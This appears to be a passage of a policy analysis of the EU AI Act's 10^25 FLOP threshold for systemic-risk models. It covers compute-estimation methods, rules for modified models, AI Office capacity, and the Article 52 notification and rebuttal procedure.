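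Anyone using such counts to predict the AI Office's workload has to adjust them further. Epoch AI includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when the list was compiled, and models whose providers may never have offered them in the EU. It leaves out fine-tuned variants of a listed model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also treats a reasoning model and the existing model it was built on as one entry, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. The Commission's rules on modified models lead to the same result for most variants, but they are not identical to Epoch AI's. The Act also counts some kinds of computation that an outside estimate may miss.

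### How the forecasts have fared

Three forecasts from 2025 tried to work out how quickly the thresholds would fill up.

| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 77 by the end of 2026 (median) | 24 by the end of 2026 (median) |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Not the focus | About 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027 |
| Erben and colleagues, 2025 | From 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 | None |

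Kumar and Manning's median looks reasonable for 10^25. It is close to the 70 or so that the 2024 pace would imply, although both figures are extrapolations and neither has been checked against a real count. In April 2026, Bertuzzi also reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's figure in the coming months.

The forecast by Erben and colleagues, which ranges from 25 models to 2,007, is too wide to be of much use. A regulator would need a small team to handle 25 models but a different law to handle 2,007. Epoch AI's count had passed the bottom of the range before the first of the three forecast dates. The top is hard to believe, because Epoch AI's entire database, which covers models of every size since 1950, has about 3,700 entries.

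Forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 seem to have been too high. The median forecast was 24 by the end of 2026, but three publicly known models have estimated compute above that line. Even the conservative scenario in Epoch AI's forecast had about ten by 2027, and it assumed disappointing progress and investment that levelled off once the clusters already under construction were finished. Progress has not been disappointing, so something else must explain the shortfall.

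Secrecy explains part of the gap between the number of models forecast and the number known. A forecast of how many models will exist cannot be tested fairly against a list of models whose compute is known, and Epoch AI had no figure for several of the leading models of 2025. But developers also seem to have changed how they use their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of it to experiment with training methods before committing to a very long run. It points out that Grok 4, pre-trained on more data than any model before it, was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If a developer can get the same ability from a smaller run, it has little reason to pay for 10^26 operations.

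It is hard to say how much of the shortfall each explanation accounts for, but the answer affects which figure to choose. If the large models exist and developers are not disclosing them, a threshold of 10^26 already covers many models, and the regulators who receive the reports will know. If developers have found ways to reach the same capabilities with less compute, that threshold could miss some of the most capable models on the market.

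### Matching the figure to the regulator's staff

Erben and colleagues name three things to balance when setting a threshold: which models and risks the law should cover, what compliance costs providers, and how many models the regulator can assess. The regulator's capacity gets less attention in the public debate, though it may be the tightest limit. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they favour a higher figure than the EU's. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2025, a threshold between 2 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have come closest to covering that many models.

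*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. That is roughly one person for each model on Epoch AI's list, not counting any models released since.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough evaluation takes three people four months, or one person-year. If all 36 people did nothing else, they could evaluate 36 models a year. If two new models arrived each month, 24 of those evaluations would go to new models and 12 to the backlog. Clearing the 33 models on the list would then take almost three years, by which time the early results would be badly out of date. The same team could evaluate the three models above 10^26 in about a month.

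The AI Office's actual burden is lighter in one respect, because the Act requires providers to evaluate their own models and the Office can choose which results to check. It can also start by requesting information, which takes less work than an evaluation. On 29 August 2026 the Commission confirmed that the Office had sent its first formal requests for information about systemic risk. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission has not published the full list. The Office still has to review all the answers, and most of the staff who can judge them are presumably the same people who would run the evaluations.

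This is the best practical argument for a high threshold, but the regulator's capacity doesn't change how risky a model is. The extra duties also do some good even when the AI Office doesn't check compliance, because they still bind the provider. Raising the figure to suit a team of 36 would free some providers from those duties as well as reduce the regulator's work. The AI Office could instead keep the lower figure and concentrate its evaluations on the models that worry it most.

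The other remedy is to hire more people. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the team from 36 to 160 people by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). AI Founders, a Czech site, expects enforcement until then to be selective and to follow complaints instead of regular inspections. In the example above, 160 people could handle the new models and clear the backlog in about three months. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

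## Counting the compute behind one model

A provider knows which chips it used and how large its model is, but it has to estimate the total number of operations. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to do this, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's architecture. A provider may use either, or another method, if it believes the result is accurate enough.

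### Two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the training time in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve.

Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

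The architecture method needs only two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model turns an input into a prediction, using each parameter in two operations per token: one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the prediction error and passes the error back to the previous layer of the model. Each of these tasks takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four and the whole step takes six. If the developer freezes some parameters, keeping their values fixed, the software can skip calculating their contributions to the error, and those parameters need four operations instead of six.

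P is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which should also reflect only the active parameters.

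The choice between counting active parameters and counting all of them can decide which class a model belongs in. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, counting only the active parameters would give 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them would give 7.1 × 10^25, well above it.

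### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because it is a dense model and Meta published unusually full details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second:

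16,384 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. This only shows that the two methods are compatible, because the training time comes from the architecture estimate. To check the estimate independently, Meta would put the training time and utilisation from its logs into the hardware formula. If Meta had logged 80 days at 40% utilisation, for example, the hardware estimate would be 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

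Utilisation is the least certain input for an outsider. Over the same 67 days, 20% utilisation would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 60% would give 5.7 × 10^25. Both are above 10^25, so the uncertainty would not change this model's class, though it could for a training run a third of the size.

The factor of 6 also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in a passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and 131,000 tokens for about 5% of it. A detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the short formula. Erben and colleagues would want the detailed calculation if developers began to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

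### How far apart the estimates are

The two methods rarely give estimates this close. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

The Commission asks providers to estimate a model's compute accurately, in their own best judgement, to within 30% of the figure they report. Providers must also document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training is complete.

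With a 30% margin, even a careful provider's estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold and still meet the accuracy rule. This can happen when the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, and if it reports 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be as low as 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission does not say how it would treat a model in this range whose true total later proved to be above the threshold.

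The freedom to choose a method makes this worse. If the architecture method gives 9 × 10^24 for a model and the hardware method gives 1.26 × 10^25, which is 1.4 times as high, a provider that calculates only the lower figure has no reason to think it has crossed the threshold. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and compare their geometric mean, here about 1.06 × 10^25, with the threshold. (The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which is about 1% lower here.) The AI Office could also use a large gap between the two figures to decide where to look for a mistake.

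Requiring both seems the better rule, because a company that spends tens of millions of euros on a training run will already have the information for each, and the extra calculation takes minutes.

### What "cumulative" includes

The formulas give the compute for one stage of training, but the Act's threshold applies to the cumulative total. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes in this total the computation for everything a developer does "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable. It gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples.

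The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues start from a narrower principle. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model's current state. According to the Joint Research Centre, its expert studies informed the Commission's guidelines, but the two sets of rules still differ in several places.

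| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, except the training of separate reward models | Count, including the attempts the model generates |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
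| Distillation | Leave out the teacher's own training | Leave out a fixed teacher's training, but count its work for the student |
| Merging models | Count the training of all the combined parameters | Count a shared base once, then add each model's separate training |
| Mixture-of-experts models | No specific rule | Count only active parameters |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Leave out | Leave out |

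Fine-tuning usually adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training. They would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about a particular technique. The Commission allows no such exception, though small omissions may fall within its 30% margin.

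#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produces. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate it if the data is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find those ten.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Of these tokens, 250 billion are synthetic. The developer obtained them by having a model with 400 billion parameters write 2.5 trillion tokens and throwing away nine tenths of the output. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter, so writing the data took:

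2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission's rule gives a total of 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the model above the threshold. Counting only the samples that the developer kept would reduce the total to 8.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues' rule would give 8.4 × 10^24, because other developers could use the same data to train other models.

Erben and colleagues see reusable synthetic data as similar to text written by people, for which nobody counts any compute. They also point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. A developer that buys private data from another company may not know how much compute was used to produce it, especially if the seller used a closed model and discarded many samples. These are good practical objections, but the recital explicitly names synthetic data generation, as Erben and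 colleagues acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have left it out.

Under the exception for public data, the developer in the example could publish its synthetic data, subtract 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring its model below the threshold without changing the model. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish synthetic data from other public data.

#### Reinforcement learning

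Reinforcement learning scores a model's many attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The recital does not mention reinforcement learning, but the technique is plainly meant to enhance capabilities. It is unclear how much of the process to count, which matters because generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them.

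AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, is an extreme example. It learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, 540 times as much as the 10^11 FLOP needed to train on it. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore have missed more than 99% of the compute. They include the search because the moves depended on the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

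The Commission's general rule leads to the same result, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. But the rule excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts. Erben and colleagues would count that compute in at least one situation, when two models improve each other during training and neither would have learned the same things alone.

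#### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. The compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data for the student probably still counts, under the rule on synthetic data.

But there is some doubt, because the Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller variant's compute includes that of the original, and that the variant remains a GPAI model if the original was one. If the same reasoning applies at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a student model that took 2 ×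 10^24 FLOP to train would be in the systemic-risk class whenever its teacher was.

That reading works well for quantisation, which makes a copy of an existing model that is cheaper to run by storing its parameters in a less precise format. It is less convincing for a student model with newly trained parameters. The Commission excludes the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and this exclusion would achieve little if the teacher's total compute still counted towards the student's. Providers of small distilled models would still be wise to ask the AI Office.

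#### Merged models

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to make a new one. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the parameters that go into the new model, but does not say what to do if the original models were built from the same base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions using another 5 × 10^23 FLOP for one and 10^24 for the other, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 8.5 × 10^24. Adding the full totals of the two versions gives 1.55 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues count the base once, which must be right because the developer performed those operations only once.

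The disagreement is sharper for mixture-of-experts models assembled from existing models. If ten models each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the combined model counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say they might reconsider if that happened.

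### Where the count goes wrong

Many errors come from using the wrong number in a correct formula. D, for example, is the number of tokens the model processes, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. One of the reference models in the Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained it on the full dataset 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and its training compute was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a compute figure 164 times too low.

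Outsiders often don't know D, because many developers publish a model's parameter count but not the amount of training data. Any error in a guess at D produces an equal percentage error in the compute estimate.

A common mistake with the hardware method is to use the peak speed for the wrong number format. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 H100s for 20 days in 8-bit format, at 40% of their 8-bit peak. The correct total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider uses the 16-bit peak by mistake, it gets 6.9 × 10^24 and wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold.

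More radical formats make it less clear what counts as a floating-point operation. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with much simpler binary operations and additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that its factor could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. But they derive this from the energy the operations use, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that all operations count equally, or with their own advice to count the operations actually performed.

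When one chip trains a model and answers users' questions at the same time, its logs don't show how much work went to each. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the peak speed of the lowest-precision format in use, which may overstate the total. They also advise regulators to accept averages for a whole cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so complete logs for every chip would be unmanageable.

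The Commission's exceptions make the hardware method harder to apply. A chip's activity log includes safety tests, the training of reward models and other work that a provider may leave out of its total. It may also include recalculating intermediate results that the software deleted to save memory. Recalculating all of them takes an extra forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. A provider that forgot to subtract this would report a third too much, an error of 25% of the reported figure, which is most of the 30% margin. Erben and colleagues warned against excluding particular techniques for this reason, and preferred the hardware method partly because it counts everything without revealing how a developer trains its models.

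If a provider keeps training a model after release, the compute count may never be final. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP each month on updates. The total passes 10^25 in the sixth month. The Commission expects providers to keep counting throughout a model's lifecycle, so the model would then enter the systemic-risk class. However, the recital refers only to computation "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that later updates don't count, although it also trains each updated version before deploying it.

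### When a modified model gets a new provider

The count also determines who is responsible for a modified model. A company that changes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the changes took more than a third as much compute as training the original. This threshold does not apply to the original provider's own updates.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that continued to train all the model's parameters would have to process more than 5.2 trillion tokens to exceed that. Fine-tuning on the scale of Meta's own would use 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold by a factor of 36. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

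The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. A company whose modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original was a systemic-risk model. In that case, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must meet the safety and security obligations and notify the Commission.

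Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its parameters, so it may be unclear who made the modification. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the parameters may be an important factor.

The rule is hardest to apply when the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

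Whether a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of the result can depend on whether anyone can estimate the original model's compute. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. The company never had more than 368 B200 chips available, and the final training run took three weeks. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If all the chips ran for the whole three weeks at 30% utilisation, the hardware formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a third of the original's compute if Alibaba used more than about 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, which with 17 billion active parameters would require about 13 trillion training tokens. Alibaba may well have used more than that, as the Commission's own examples include much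 smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. In that case, Thomson Reuters would not be the provider. But if nobody could estimate the original's compute, and the original was not a systemic-risk model, the substitute threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The modification would be more than thirteen times that, and Thomson Reuters would be the provider.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model that another provider trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company added less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't count as a provider. The original provider's model is still at 9 × 10^24. On the Commission's wording, neither company seems to owe the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, although the original provider would have crossed the threshold if it had done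 the extra training itself.

### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

The Commission justifies the one-third figure by saying that it expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring the change directly.

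Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores in four broad cognitive domains. The evaluator adds up the differences between the original and modified models' scores, counting gains and losses alike. If the scores change from 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5 to 3.0, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.5, the distance is 0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0, or 1.2. A distance above a set limit would make the modified version a new model. If each score keeps moving in the same direction, the distances from successive modifications add up, so a series of small changes could eventually exceed the limit. The Commission's rule applies to each company's modification separately.

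Another method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to every option, corrects for chance agreement, and produces a score from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). This method detects narrow changes that a broad profile would miss, but its result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because GPAI models are defined by their broad abilities.

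Profiles have a serious weakness for this purpose because they can miss a change in risk. If a company removed a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without making it better or worse at the four kinds of task, the risk would change but the profile would stay almost the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a measure of how a model tends to behave, which they leave for future work.

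They are cautious about using compute as a cheaper substitute for these tests, because some fine-tuning methods achieve much more than others with the same compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They recommend applying each popular method at different strengths, measuring how the capability profile changes, and setting a compute limit only if compute predicts the change.

The Thomson Reuters model is a reason to take that advice. If Alibaba did use 30 trillion tokens, the modification took about 15% of the original compute by the estimate above, less than half of what the Commission's rule requires. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the model's score rose from 70.6% to 85.7% on a test of legal tasks and from 51.5% to 97.3% on political neutrality, but fell from 43.9% to 39.9% on coding. Whether these changes make it a new model depends on the limit chosen, which Pacchiardi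 and colleagues consider a decision for policymakers. Their tests would also cost a small company far more than looking up the original model's compute and dividing it by three.

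## Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

The first three paragraphs of Article 52 set out how a provider notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP and how it may contest the model's classification as posing systemic risk.

### The two-week deadline

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the requirement is met or it "becomes known that it will be met". This usually becomes known before the requirement is met, so most notifications should concern models that do not exist yet.

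The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, so read literally, it would also apply to a provider whose model matched the best on the market after only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But the European Commission confirms in its FAQ that it does not expect notifications for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the notification should give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. The second digit means little, because with the 30% margin for error the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The AI Office has an email address for notifications and offers practical guidance on making them, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of a Commission web page.

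A provider gains no legal advantage by failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission learns of the model some other way, it can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, not from the date of the decision.

### When a provider "knows"

The Act's preamble explains why providers can notify the Commission early. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The recital does not specify how long before.

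In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about a model's final compute:

| Point | Typical timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
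| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips | Late for prevention |
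| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

They prefer the fourth point, when the developer has finished its scaling experiments and committed the chips but has not yet used most of the compute. Scaling experiments are small training runs that help the developer predict how a large one will turn out. Any earlier notice would rest on weaker estimates, and waiting longer would mean giving notice after the main expense had begun.

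The study is less consistent about when this point occurs. The table puts it at most two weeks before training. Elsewhere, the study gives one to three weeks before training as the time when developers typically have enough certainty, and three to four weeks before as the time when they typically finalise the allocation of compute. The difference would matter to a regulator that needed a month to prepare an evaluation. Developers rarely publish their schedules, and much of the study's guidance comes from limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

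Erben and colleagues also want the provider to send more information than the Commission requires, including the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned training times, and a timetable. The AI Office could then recalculate the compute figure itself. Under their proposal, the provider would send a fuller notification when training ends and another when the model is final.

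The European Commission's guidelines point to roughly the same moment but require less certainty. A provider should estimate its model's compute before the large pre-training run begins. It may have to notify the Commission if it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must update it as the model develops.

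How early a provider can foresee crossing the threshold depends mostly on how far above it the provider plans to go. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP will cross 10^25 even if it uses only a tenth of that, so it arguably knows months ahead, at the infrastructure stage. A company planning 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may not know until training is almost over, since a run 10% shorter than planned would stay below the threshold. In practice, a provider can probably count the two weeks from its formal estimate, because that is the step the Commission describes. If it makes the estimate only a few days before training, the deadline will fall after training has begun.

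Continuous training has no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider should notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The model from the previous section starts at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and gains 1.5 × 10^23 a month. If its provider has committed to a year of updates, it knows at release that the model will cross the threshold, but if it approves each update separately, it may not know until it approves the sixth.

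### What the Commission accepts and rejects as grounds

A provider needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" about the model's "specific characteristics" to win the exception in Article 52(2). If the arguments do not meet this standard, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them.

The main ground in the guidelines for contesting the presumption is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit any information it has on the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle.

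The Commission then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This wording is in the guidelines but not in Article 52. Calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, but "manifestly" implies that a reasonable doubt is not enough. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts from a better position than one whose model used 10^26.

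A provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, which leaves open whether risk needs separate proof. The guidelines' only example of such an argument is one the Commission rejects, namely that existing or planned safeguards take a model out of the class. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must assess and mitigate, though the safeguards can count towards that duty. This makes sense, because a provider that escaped the class by adding safeguards would no longer have a legal duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

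It is harder to say what counts as a safeguard. The provider of model D, one of the four invented models used earlier, removed hazardous biology from its training data. This removal could count as a specific characteristic of the model or as a safety measure. The guidelines treat data curation as relevant to capability, which favours calling it a characteristic. But in its FAQ the European Commission asks whether the model would be free of systemic risk "even without implemented safety and security measures", which favours calling it a safety measure. Either way, the provider would probably fail to rebut the presumption. D matches the best model in general ability, so its provider would also have to rule out other systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks.

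If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file. The final decision must include reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it.

The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's challenge. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only from the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

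### Proving that an untrained model will be behind

The Commission wants notice before training, and under Article 52(2) the provider presents its arguments with that notice, so the arguments are due before anyone can test the model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that providers could compare the planned model's architecture or functions with those of existing models. The law firm DLA Piper points out that it can be difficult to show that emergent properties (abilities the developer did not aim for) "have not, and will not" appear.

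In its FAQ, the European Commission has softened the rule. The Commission may consider new information that a provider sends after notifying, and a decision may allow for uncertainty and set conditions for a later reassessment. A provider could therefore include a forecast in its notification and add test results when training ends.

Forecasts could be more useful if the AI Office knew which providers forecast accurately. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to predict a model's test results before full training. The regulator could then compare the predictions with the actual scores and impose further requirements on developers that predicted poorly.

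Even with perfect forecasts, the provider would not know what it had to prove, because the Commission has not defined how many models count as "the most advanced" or how far behind them a model must be. DLA Piper describes the criteria as "qualitative and discretionary". The guidelines also base the comparison on the most advanced models "at the time of notification", but a model notified before training may not be finished for another six months. A model that will match today's best models could be well behind newer ones by the time it is released.

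A model may also fall behind the most advanced models after its provider has notified the Commission. Article 52 gives providers an express right to request reassessment later if the Commission designated their model, but not if the model was classified through the compute presumption. The Commission's willingness in the FAQ to consider new information may fill this gap, although it does not discuss this case.

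Under Article 52(2), providers can argue that a model above the threshold "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but this may be true of most models above it. If about 70 models have now passed 10^25 FLOP, as the extrapolation from 2024 suggests, and 20 of them are near the frontier, the providers of the other 50 could all make a respectable case. Erben and colleagues think the current threshold already catches previous generations of models that likely pose no systemic risk. An exception cannot easily correct a threshold that is wrong for most of the models above it, particularly if the Commission has to decide each case separately. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported both revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, which suggests that they did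 not think the existing mechanism was enough.

### An older-generation model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a new model at the level of the invented model B, which was among the best two years ago and is now well behind. The new model is dense, with 200 billion parameters, and will process 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Training takes about 72 days on 8,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The company makes its final estimate and commits the chips ten days before training starts.

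| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −10 | The company knows it will cross the threshold, and the two weeks begin |
| 0 | Training starts |
| 4 | Deadline for notification |
| 36 | Compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the extra duties begin |
| 72 | Training ends, and the company can test the finished model |

In its notification, the company forecasts from its scaling experiments that the model will score between 50% and 60% on difficult tests on which the leading models score 90%. It adds that its planned compute is only twice the threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

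This is a good case by the Commission's own criteria. The Commission could accept it on condition that the company notifies again if the finished model scores above 60% or if the company adds a long round of reinforcement learning. The extra duties would presumably never begin if the acceptance arrived on day 30, but if it arrived on day 100, the company would have been subject to them for 64 days despite being right from the start.

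The company could win this argument by showing that other models are much better, regardless of how dangerous its own model is. Model B can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a new model at its level might too. If the company won, it would have no duty under Article 55 to evaluate the new model for that danger or reduce it. The Commission could still designate the model separately, but it would first need to find out about the danger.

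A provider that had already released such a model would find the argument easier, since it could submit real scores. If it released the model before 2 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply, and by then the model will be even further behind.

### No public decisions by December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any provider appears to have disclosed a notification under Article 52, an attempt to rebut the presumption, or a decision on such an attempt. Providers have probably notified the Commission, because the duty to do so has applied since August 2025. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission FAQ on the start of enforcement, confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Neither the FAQ nor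 the Commission's press release of 30 July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names any models.

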